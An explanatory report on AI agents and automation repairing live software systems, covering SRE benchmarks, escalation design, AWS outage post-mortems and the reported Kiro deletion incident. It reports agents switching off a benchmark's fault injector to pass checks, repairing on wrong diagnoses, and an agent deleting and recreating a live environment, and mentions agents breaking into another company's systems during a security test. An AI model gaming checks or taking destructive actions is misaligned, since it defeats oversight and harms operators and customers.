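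The tests covered two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and STRATUS with two different models. Each attempted every problem three times without "noise" and three times with it. Noise meant brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. The table gives the success rate without noise, then with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
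|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired more problems in the quiet system than it diagnosed correctly. When its diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired the problem 61.5% of the time, and these cases made up about 30% of its successful repairs. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual fix without understanding the cause. In other cases it noticed that the problem persisted, formed a new explanation and tried again. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

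Many of the repairs that work come with a wrong explanation. That is acceptable if the only goal is to restore the service, but an operator who approves repairs by judging the agent's explanations might reject a good repair because its explanation doesn't make sense, or learn to ignore the explanations altogether. The agent's extra repair attempts also matter, because each one changes the system that she may later have to fix.

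A poor benchmark can also reward repairs that only silence the alarm. Clark and colleagues point out that a simple loop that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, without fixing the fault. Agents in ITBench and AIOpsLab, another benchmark, could also find and switch off the program that injects the fault. SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the system instead of the alarm.

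Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. Noise had little effect on repairs for three of the four agents, but the repair score of STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 17 percentage points.

SREGym includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, so its results give some idea of how newer models do on those older tests. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of these problems, Codex 57.8%, and STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 63.7%. On 13 problems of a kind that the older benchmarks lacked, the rates were lower: 28.2% for Claude Code, 15.4% for Codex and 17.9% for STRATUS.

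In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally returned read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. In another, Clark and colleagues created a retry storm by setting programs to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, running the system under heavy load, and briefly overloading its processors. No agent identified both conditions that combined to cause the failure in problems of this kind, and fixing only the trigger would leave the storm running.

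These rates are imprecise because they come from just 13 problems. Claude Code's rate was much higher with noise (48.7%) than without it, and noise is unlikely to have helped that much. There are also possible conflicts of interest. Several of the researchers who built SREGym had also built STRATUS, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the diagnoses, was the model inside two of the tested agents. When the researchers checked the grader on 100 diagnoses, it agreed with a human expert on 95.

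Other benchmarks suggest that even correct diagnoses can be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report that agents tested on OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failures, named the right service 76% of the time. They traced a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5% of cases and found the complete set of causes in 20.7%. On ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 on-call tasks, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. An agent that identifies only the faulty service may restart it when it should roll back a release.

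### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym, an agent handles one problem at a time and knows there is something to fix. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents a continuous stream of faults without telling them when each one begins. Each run injects about 60 faults over an hour, increasingly close together, with around six active at once on average. The agent starts work every two minutes, sees all the alarms so far, and has 110 seconds each time.

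A fault earns up to three points: one if the agent links it to the right alarms ($a$), another if it also identifies the faulty service and the exact code or setting responsible ($b$), and a third if it then repairs the fault ($c$). Over $N$ faults, the score out of 100 is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

An agent that tries a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole application, loses half its score, but none did.

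Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group the alarms and calls a language model (Kimi K2.5) once per turn, had the best score, 41.3. The second-best method, a set of rules with no language model, scored 33.5. Claude Code and Codex scored between 8.1 and 20.4, depending on the model. Tian and colleagues built both of the leading methods, though Keep-agent relies on an existing open-source tool for its rules.

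The systems tested repaired almost none of the faults. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, or about four faults across three runs, and was achieved by a rule-based system with no language model. Many agents linked alarms to faults reasonably well, but as faults accumulated, they wrote many more reports and made few additional repairs. One agent went from about 4 reports per turn to 36.

The 2.4% is a harsh measure, because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. Claude Code took about 12 minutes on average to repair a problem in SREGym, so many of those repairs would have come too late in SRE-Marathon. In one SRE-Marathon run, it found the faulty service, tried two useless changes and a third that the benchmark blocked, and then made the right repair two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for the repair to take effect. Real faults don't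 usually disappear after 12 minutes, so an agent in a company would have more time, but the damage would also last longer.

Having fewer faults to repair seemed to help one agent. It repaired 16.7% of the faults end to end in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full runs. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

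Some agents seemed to make the service worse. Tian and colleagues measured how much customer traffic was degraded (failed or slow) and compared it with a run in which nobody did anything. Using the model Kimi K2.5, Codex had 32% more degraded traffic than the run with no action, and a method called RAG had 50% more. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, both had less. However, these figures are noisy. An agent called Orbit apparently made no repairs, yet its runs had 1% and 7% less degraded traffic than the run with no action. Differences of a few percent are therefore not meaningful, and repeated runs would be needed to show whether the larger ones are real.

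Neither benchmark paper tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026. Tian and colleagues also kept each run under $8, which probably ruled out the most expensive models. The scores therefore probably underestimate what the best agents can now do. It's less clear whether a stronger model would stop pursuing the first anomaly it finds.

### Letting the system choose not to repair

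Both benchmarks reward an agent for repairing things and give it no credit for recognising that it should leave a problem to a person. Dai and colleagues built that choice into their repair system, the one that checks how far a repair's effects would spread and whether it can be undone. At each step the system chooses from

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{exec}} \cup \{\text{escalate},\ \text{wait},\ \text{do nothing}\}$$

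where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{exec}}$ is the set of available repairs. To escalate is to pass the problem to a person, and to wait is to collect more evidence before deciding.

The system earns a reward $r$ of +1 for a repair that resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or for escalating, and a negative amount for a repair that fails or does harm. A separate cost $c$ counts the failed and harmful repairs. The aim is to find the decision rule $\pi$ that solves

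$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ gives later results less weight and $\epsilon$ is the highest rate of wrong repairs that the operator will accept. This differs from the rule $p > C/(C+L)$, under which a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Here the operator sets a limit that more successful repairs can't buy off.

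When an incident arrives, the system first discards the repairs that fail its risk checks. It then picks the most promising of the rest and carries it out only if doing so looks better than asking a person. If the risk checks rule out every repair, it escalates or waits.

Dai and colleagues set the limit on wrong repairs, $\epsilon$, at 10%, but the system made wrong repairs in 11.2% of cases, even though the test cases came from the same practice application as the training data.

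Escalation also makes the system's repairs look more successful than they were. The system resolved 78.6% of incidents, compared with 76.1% for a fixed repair manual, but the system's figure includes incidents that a person resolved after the system passed them on. No incidents were passed to a person under the manual. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as the formula implies, and the system passed on 36.5% of them, then about 18% of the repairs it carried out were wrong, almost the same as the manual's 18.3%.

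Leaving a case to a person is still much better than making a bad repair. But on this reading, most of the safety came from leaving cases to people, which takes their time, and very little came from choosing better repairs. A company that adopted such a system to reduce its engineers' workload would have to choose between that goal and the added safety.

### Agents already at work

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), by Malik of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes a system that repairs part of a large cloud company's network. One agent classifies the incident, another writes a repair plan, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if it failed. Before each repair, the system checks which customers the repair could affect, whether there is enough spare equipment, and whether other work under way could make the effects worse.

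The design gives agents more authority as they prove reliable. Malik numbers levels differently from Zhao and colleagues, so the last column gives the closest matching level.

| Malik's level | What the agent may do | Closest authority level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out | L1 |
| 1, supervised | Act after a person approves | L3 |
| 2, monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards | L4 |
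| 3, autonomous | Act without any human involvement in approved categories | L4 |
| 4, self-improving | Also revise its own repair procedures | None |

To gain more authority, an agent has to perform well for a minimum period on several measures, including how often its repairs succeed, how often they are unnecessary, and how often people overrule it. It can also lose authority automatically. If it starts failing at one type of incident, it loses authority for that type only. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

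Automatic demotion is a good idea because nobody has to notice the problem and persuade others to act during an outage. But it depends on the system detecting its own failures. It would also hand the work back to people when many repairs are failing at once and the engineers may be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

The rate at which people overrule the agent is a weaker test, because a low rate could mean either that the agent is usually right or that people have stopped checking its work. The experiments on automation bias suggest that both happen, so a company could promote an agent because its supervisors had stopped paying attention. The company can check for this by adding deliberately bad plans to the approval queue and counting how many of them the supervisors reject.

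At levels below Level 4, people can read the agent's procedures and know roughly what it will do. At Level 4, the agent can rewrite those procedures, so someone has to review each revision. Otherwise, the limits that people approved may no longer describe what the agent does.

Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Malik also reports that fewer than 5% of its repairs were needless, and that none of these affected customers. The results are impressive if they hold up, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or compare similar incidents with and without the system. It also doesn't explain how needless repairs were identified, which is hard because a device that was healthy all along would pass the same check after a repair. Zhao and colleagues didn't include this system in their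 audit, but the evidence would be E3 on the scale they used.

Engineers choose the "well-understood" categories because they already know how to fix those faults, so a 90% success rate there is compatible with the much lower rates on SREGym's unfamiliar problems. The 90% rate supports giving agents authority over a list of routine repairs, as Malik's system does.

Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, in a more limited way, according to *Claude on call*, an article by one of the company's engineers. Claude investigates failures in the software that tests and releases the company's code, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are proposed code changes, which an engineer reviews before they take effect. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. A person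 switched it off, and Claude confirmed three minutes later that the problem was gone.

A separate agent has more authority. It has the engineer's own permissions and can change the share of traffic that a new feature receives without asking each time. Claude also adds lessons from past incidents to a file that it reads at the start of every investigation, which helps if the lessons are right. The article is partly an advertisement for the product, and it reports how quickly the analyses arrive but not how often they are correct.

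Commercial products are spreading too, though it's hard to tell from their descriptions what they can do. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them using the vendors' own documents. Databricks and ServiceNow got the top rating for automatic repair, but the Databricks product, which was still in preview, makes a fix only after a user approves it. The products that automate the most also require customers to run the most on the vendor's platform, so a customer would depend on one company for the alarm, the repair and the record of whether the repair worked.

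### Who should answer the alarm first?

In August 2026 two software engineers disagreed publicly about how much of this work AI agents should do. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that an agent should answer every alarm and call a person only when it meets something new. He says companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so miss early signs of trouble. Because agents are cheaper to use, he argues, companies could monitor thousands of weak signals, have an agent investigate each one, and let engineers approve or reject the fixes. Tane is building a company based on this idea and offers no measurements to support it.

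In terms of the repair threshold $C/(C+L)$, he is saying that $C$, the cost of responding to a false alarm, has fallen sharply. That is a strong argument for investigating more alarms. If checking the logs costs a few cents, it is worth doing even when 99 alarms in 100 are false. But $C$ hasn't fallen for repairs, because restarting a healthy database does as much damage when an agent does it as when a person does.

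Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and the agents to succeed in many cases, but he worries about incidents that are too complex for them. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person, whereas Hochstein thinks it may try to repair the system, fail, and make things worse before anyone else gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

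He also argues that more capable agents may be harder to predict, because they won't necessarily become more like the human colleagues whose actions an engineer can roughly anticipate. As a warning, he points to agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an OpenAI security test.

Parts of the scenario that Hochstein predicts have occurred in benchmarks. STRATUS kept trying repairs when its diagnosis was wrong, and Claude Code made two useless changes before finding the right one. Some agents in SRE-Marathon may have done more harm than good. These results don't show how often an agent would make a serious incident worse. To measure that, a benchmark would have to include problems the agent can't solve, let the agent call a person at any time, and record how long the person took to fix what was left.

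Tane proposes a trial that any team could run. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access investigates the team's noisiest alarm and posts its conclusion before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often its engineers found something the agent had missed. This is cheap and safe, but engineers who have just read a confident explanation are less likely to look for another one, so the trial would overstate the agent's performance. It would be fairer to have the engineers write down their own conclusions before reading the agent's, at least for a random sample of the alarms.

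Even a fair version of this trial would test only diagnosis, so it couldn't justify letting the agent make repairs. A team that does allow repairs can guard against Hochstein's scenario by limiting failed attempts. After two failures, for instance, the system could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and call an engineer, with a list of the agent's changes. This rule would sometimes stop an agent just before it found the right repair, as it would have stopped Claude Code, but the engineer would have two changes to understand instead of twenty.

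## Outage reports from cloud services

A bad repair in a benchmark damages only a practice application, but cloud companies have run automatic repair on live services for many years, and some publish detailed accounts of their worst outages. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, published accounts of large outages in April 2011 and October 2025. Both times, software that normally keeps the service running made the outage bigger or longer. AWS had an interest in looking good, but it also had the logs, and its accounts include many unflattering details.

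### April 2011: a storm of copying

AWS sells virtual disks called volumes. It keeps copies of each volume on more than one storage computer, or node, so the data survives if a node breaks. If a node loses contact with the node that holds another copy, the software treats the other node as failed and looks for space to make a new copy, which is called re-mirroring. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), finding the space normally takes milliseconds. The customer can't use the volume until the system has settled which copy is the main one, and AWS describes the volume as "stuck" during that time.

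A node that stops responding has usually failed, so the rule normally works well. On 21 April 2011, it was wrong about many nodes at once. At 12:47 a.m. Pacific time, engineers were upgrading the main storage network in one Availability Zone, a group of data-centre facilities that AWS runs separately from the others in the same region. They meant to move traffic from one main router to another, but sent it to a smaller back-up network that couldn't carry it. This left many nodes with no working network.

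The engineers reversed the change and the network came back. By then the nodes were treating their old copies as lost, and they all began searching for space to store new ones at the same time. They soon filled the free space in their cluster and kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the zone were stuck.

The scale mattered because spare space was limited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster has room for 50 extra copies. If 10 volumes each lose a copy, all 10 find space at once, but if 200 do, 150 are left searching. The search doesn't free any space, because nodes keep the old data until another node confirms that it has taken over. This precaution protects customers from losing data.

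Two flaws then made things worse. The nodes didn't wait long enough between failed searches, and a bug could crash a node while it was closing many copying requests at the same time. The bug normally caused very few crashes, if any, but now there were far more requests than usual. Nodes began to crash, which left more volumes short of a copy and led to more requests, creating a repair storm.

The trouble also spread to healthy zones. Software called the control plane handled requests to create and attach volumes for the whole region, using one shared pool of workers. Requests to create volumes in the broken zone were slow to time out and eventually filled the entire pool. At 2:40 a.m. the team switched off volume creation in the affected zone, and ten minutes later the rest of the region had recovered. But the crashing nodes also relied on the control plane to determine which copy was the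 main one, and by 5:30 a.m. errors were rising across the region again. At 8:20 a.m. the team began cutting the cluster off from the control plane. That protected the other zones, but customers in the affected zone could no longer manage their volumes.

The team didn't develop a way to stop the nodes' searches without blocking their other traffic until 11:30 a.m. After that the cluster stopped getting worse. For almost eleven hours, AWS's engineers could see that a repair process was doing harm and could limit its effects elsewhere, but they couldn't stop it, apparently because they had no ready-made way to turn it off.

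They also missed some errors. For about eleven hours, customers in the healthy zones often couldn't start new computers that used these volumes. The alarms didn't monitor that part of the control plane closely enough, so these errors were lost among the many others from the broken cluster.

Recovering the stuck volumes took much longer than stopping the storm. The team didn't want to wipe the crashed nodes, which might still hold data that customers needed, so staff physically moved spare servers from elsewhere in the region. The change that had ended the storm slowed this work because it also made nodes less likely to contact the new servers. The team had to loosen it carefully to avoid flooding the old servers again. It began adding large amounts of storage at about 2 a.m. on 22 April, and by 12:30 p.m. it had restored all but 2.2% of the volumes in the zone. Customers there could manage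 their volumes again at 6:15 p.m. on 23 April. The team recovered most of the remaining volumes from backups and by examining failed machines, but it could not restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes to a consistent state.

Some customers paid for databases with a second copy in another zone, and the software was supposed to switch to that copy automatically. In 2.5% of these databases it didn't. AWS attributes this to a bug that left the main copy in a state where switching could have lost data, so a person had to step in. Once the bug had occurred, leaving the decision to a person was the right response.

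AWS added spare capacity and fixed the crash. It changed the nodes so that after a large interruption they would wait longer between attempts and try to reach their old copies before looking for new space. It also planned to stop one zone's problems from using up the whole region's control plane. Because a human mistake had started the outage, AWS wanted to automate more of the network-change procedure. It also wanted to build the engineers' improvised recovery methods into the software. Both make sense, although recovery software that runs only in a disaster is rarely exercised.

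### October 2025: an address that the software could not restore

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the network addresses of working machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically as machines fail or new ones join.

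AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how automation emptied DynamoDB's DNS record, which other computers use to find the service. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in different zones so that the work continues if one fails.

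The plan numbers here are made up, but the steps are the real ones:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts work. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produces many more plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 150.
4. At the same moment, A finally reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. It checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check is now out of date.
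5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. But plan 100 is now in use, so every network address in the entry disappears.

Engineers call this a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. Having three Enactors made the service more robust against the loss of one but also made this bug possible. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a newer plan, so the automation couldn't repair the error it had caused.

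DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the problem to the service's DNS entry. The outage had also broken some internal tools that they needed to get much further, and they had these working by 1:15 a.m. They restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., and by 2:40 a.m. customers could connect again.

Customers also had trouble reporting what they saw. AWS's support site moved to another region, as planned, but a program that supplied account information was returning wrong data. The designers had set the site to bypass that program if a request to it failed, but not if it returned wrong data, so the site blocked legitimate users until 2:40 a.m.

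The outage lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about four-fifths of it came after DynamoDB was working again. Most of the delay began with EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A manager program must hold a "lease" on each physical server before it can start new virtual computers there. Renewing a lease depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for more than two hours by the time DynamoDB returned. The managers then tried to renew them across the whole fleet, but the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the software queued another attempt.

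Suppose a manager can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. Once more than 500 are waiting, a new request expires before the manager reaches it. Its replacement joins the back of the queue, and the manager may end up processing only expired requests. AWS says the real managers went into "congestive collapse" and made no progress.

The engineers had no established procedure for this and moved carefully to avoid causing more damage. After several attempts, they reduced the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. But the program that sends network settings to new virtual computers now had a backlog too, so new computers started without a working connection until 10:36 a.m.

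It also caused many false alarms. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many computers, regularly check each one's health and stop using any that fail. The new computers were going into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed although nothing was wrong with the machines. When a machine passed the next check, it returned to service, and then another check failed. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic response that withdrew a zone's capacity from service. This left some applications with too few machines for their traffic.

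AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal, which returned the healthy machines to service. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Control was much easier than in 2011 because the automation had an off switch and using it solved the immediate problem, but the engineers took more than two and a half hours to use it. With thousands of failed health checks on the screen, switching off the system that removes unhealthy machines can't have looked like an obvious remedy.

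Other AWS services had their own automatic responses. The table lists those that AWS describes as doing harm.

| Automatic action | Why it did harm | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| DNS clean-up deletes old plans | One of the old plans was in use | Restored the entry by hand by 2:25 a.m. |
| EC2 managers retry expired leases | The retries kept the queue too long to clear | Cut incoming work and restarted managers from 4:14 a.m. |
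| Load balancers withdraw capacity after failed checks | Much of the capacity was healthy | Switched off the withdrawal at 9:36 a.m. |
| Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces servers whose credentials have expired | New servers couldn't start, so customers' clusters stayed locked partway through the change | Stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. and finished repairs at 4:05 a.m. the next day |
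| Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, loses computers after failed health checks | It couldn't start enough replacements | Held back less urgent work until capacity returned at 11:27 a.m. |

Redshift's case resembles that of the gaming platform whose software took servers offline before their replacements were ready. A system that first checked whether EC2 could start new servers would have left the old ones in place for a while, and some customers might have regained access to their data a day earlier.

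AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against bad plans. It is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can withdraw when checks fail, the sort of rate limit that an action envelope should contain. It also promised to test the lease recovery at scale, and to slow incoming work in the system that distributes network settings when its queue grows. The last two changes would also help with many triggers other than a faulty DNS entry.

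### Outages that outlast their cause

AWS wrote about these two outages because they were so bad, which makes them hard to generalise from. In 2022, Huang and colleagues studied metastable failures, in which a feedback loop keeps a system failing after the original cause has gone. They found 21 cases in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and include the 2011 outage. They attributed at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over the previous decade to metastable failures.

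Most of the cases lasted for hours, most commonly 4 to 10, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or unnoticed bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge of traffic. In over half of the cases, engineers reduced the load to restore service. Often they didn't know how much to reduce it by, so recovery took longer and sometimes also involved restarting servers.

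The count depends on judgement because public reports often leave out the details that would prove a feedback loop was at work. Huang and colleagues mark several of their cases as only plausible. They could also find only failures bad enough for a company to write about, so four out of 15 is a share of AWS's worst outages and can't be applied to outages in general.

In the Twitter case, a feedback loop formed without retries. Engineers ran a test that put a core service under peak load on a busy day. As requests queued up, the computers' memory filled, and the automatic process that clears unused data had to work harder. This slowed the requests, which made the queue longer. Reducing the load stopped the success rate from falling further, but the rate stayed below the company's target for many minutes until the service restarted.

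In 2020, a database cluster that normally ran at only 10% to 30% of its capacity had a severe shock. It recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, and the incident lasted about ten minutes. Spare capacity is expensive, but because this cluster already had it, engineers did not have to add it by moving servers between buildings, as AWS engineers did in 2011.

The October 2025 outage happened too late to be included in the study, but its EC2 lease problem fits the pattern well, because it continued after DynamoDB had recovered and ended only when engineers intervened. AWS called the problem "congestive collapse", a term that Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, also use for metastable failures in general.

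### How often people have to step in

The largest study of automation in public incident reports comes from the VOID, a database of more than 10,000 accounts of software incidents. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing", "retry storm" and "alert". She found 459 reports and narrowed them down to 189. For each incident, she labelled whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution. She also recorded whether people had to intervene and whether the company planned further changes to its automation.

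People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. Nash concludes that automation can unexpectedly make incidents worse and that human intervention is still essential.

The AWS outages support both conclusions, but the 75% doesn't mean that automatic repair fails three times out of four, because some of the systems in the study were never meant to repair anything. When an alarm wakes an engineer who then fixes the fault, the alarm has worked as intended, even though a person had to intervene.

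The larger problem is that successful automatic repairs rarely produce a report. AWS mentions in its 2011 account that some re-mirroring is always going on in the background. The same software that caused the storm completes these repairs successfully, but nobody writes an incident report about them because they take milliseconds and no customer notices.

Suppose a company's automation deals with 10,000 faults in a year, fixing 9,900 by itself and needing human help with the other 100. The company publishes reports on 30 of the faults that needed human help and 10 of those that didn't. A researcher who reads all 40 reports will find that people were needed in 75% of them, although they were needed for only 1% of all the faults. The researcher would find the same 75% if the automation had fixed only half of the faults by itself and the company had published the same number of reports of each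 kind.

In general,

$$\frac{\text{reports in which people were needed}}{\text{reports in which they were not}} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{r_p}{r_a}$$

where $h$ is the share of faults that need people, $r_p$ is the chance that the company publishes a report on such a fault, and $r_a$ is the chance that it publishes one on a fault that the automation fixed alone. A figure of 75% means that the left side equals 3. If people are really needed for 1% of faults, then $r_p$ must be about 300 times $r_a$. That's quite believable for large cloud services, where automatic repairs are constant and reports are rare. But since nobody knows the ratio, nobody can work back from the 75% to $h$.

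The VOID also contains few accounts of near misses, according to InfoQ, a site for software developers. The VOID's researchers suggest that near misses are harder to detect, that they don't set off a company's formal incident process, and that publicising them can make the company look bad. So automatic repairs that nearly caused an outage are probably as hard to find in the database as repairs that worked, and so are cases where an engineer stopped a bad repair in time.

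In Google's interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash complains that the industry talks a lot about failures and too little about why things go well. She credits experts with preventing incidents as well as resolving them, and argues that companies will need more experts as they use more AI. She may be right, but outage reports can't show how much experts contribute and how much routine automatic repairs do, because both kinds of success leave little trace.

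Unlike outage reports, uptime figures also cover the days when nothing failed. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025. The missing 0.16% is about 14 hours, so by his count nearly all of the year's downtime came from the October outage. His figure for five years is 99.95%, or about 22 hours of downtime. That is a good record for a service that constantly repairs itself, but it doesn't show how much worse the record would be, or how much shorter the October outage would have been, without the automatic repairs.

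Researchers would need companies' internal logs of every repair, including the successful ones, to learn how often automatic repair helps. They would also need some faults that the software left alone, for comparison. Microsoft collected such data for Narya. Public outage reports are better for learning how automatic repair goes wrong. Engineers can use them to establish that a certain chain of events is possible and to see which switch they would have needed.

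### An AI agent with permission to delete

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the claims, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, several employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

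Amazon confirmed an interruption in December but denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

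The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, because both accept that an AI tool was involved. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's position that this involvement was a coincidence. Both accounts also fit a simple explanation, in which the agent chose a destructive repair and the permissions that should have stopped it were too broad.

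Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions matter more when an agent holds them, because engineers often have far more access than they would ever use and rely on their own caution to avoid misusing it. Deleting and rebuilding a system is a sensible fix for a test copy that nobody depends on, though an engineer would probably hesitate to do it to a service with customers. An agent may not make that distinction unless its permissions enforce it or the software separately checks how far a repair will spread and whether anyone can undo it.

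It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation, while the employee quoted by the Financial Times described agents working without intervention. Both could be true if an engineer approved the work in general terms or accepted a request without reading it closely, in which case the approval step would not have been an effective check.

Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. This is a sensible response to either version of events, because a second person now checks the permissions.

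In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk for software engineers, Reed argues that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. The evidence is a set of stories about incidents that AI made worse, which can't establish a figure like that, but the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about could well slow recovery.

The Kiro incident is weaker evidence than the two big outages, because AWS published hour-by-hour accounts of those, while the public knows about the Kiro incident from anonymous employees and a company rebuttal. It became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had written an internal analysis, but an interruption to one minor service in one region would not normally lead to a public report. Other companies may well have had similar incidents that outsiders never heard about, as well as a great many successful repairs by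 agents.

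## Accident reports from aircraft and power grids

A public agency investigates an airliner crash, whereas cloud companies investigate their own outages. Flight recorders show second by second what the software did and how the pilots responded. The body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid also publishes reviews of serious disturbances. Readers can usually work out from these reports what the misleading signal was, how the software responded, and what chance people had to stop the software.

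### The software that kept pushing the nose down

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. On both flights, software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave wrong readings.

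The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose easier to pull up at steep angles. Boeing added MCAS to make the plane handle more like the older models. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too steep, MCAS brought the nose down without the pilot's approval by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

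A single MCAS activation lasted up to about nine seconds and moved the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. The pilot could interrupt and reverse it with a thumb switch. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could activate again if the measured angle of attack was still too high, and there was no limit on how many times this could happen.

Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by only 2. After five rounds, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, the same as after one uncorrected activation. If each round takes 20 seconds, this happens in under two minutes.

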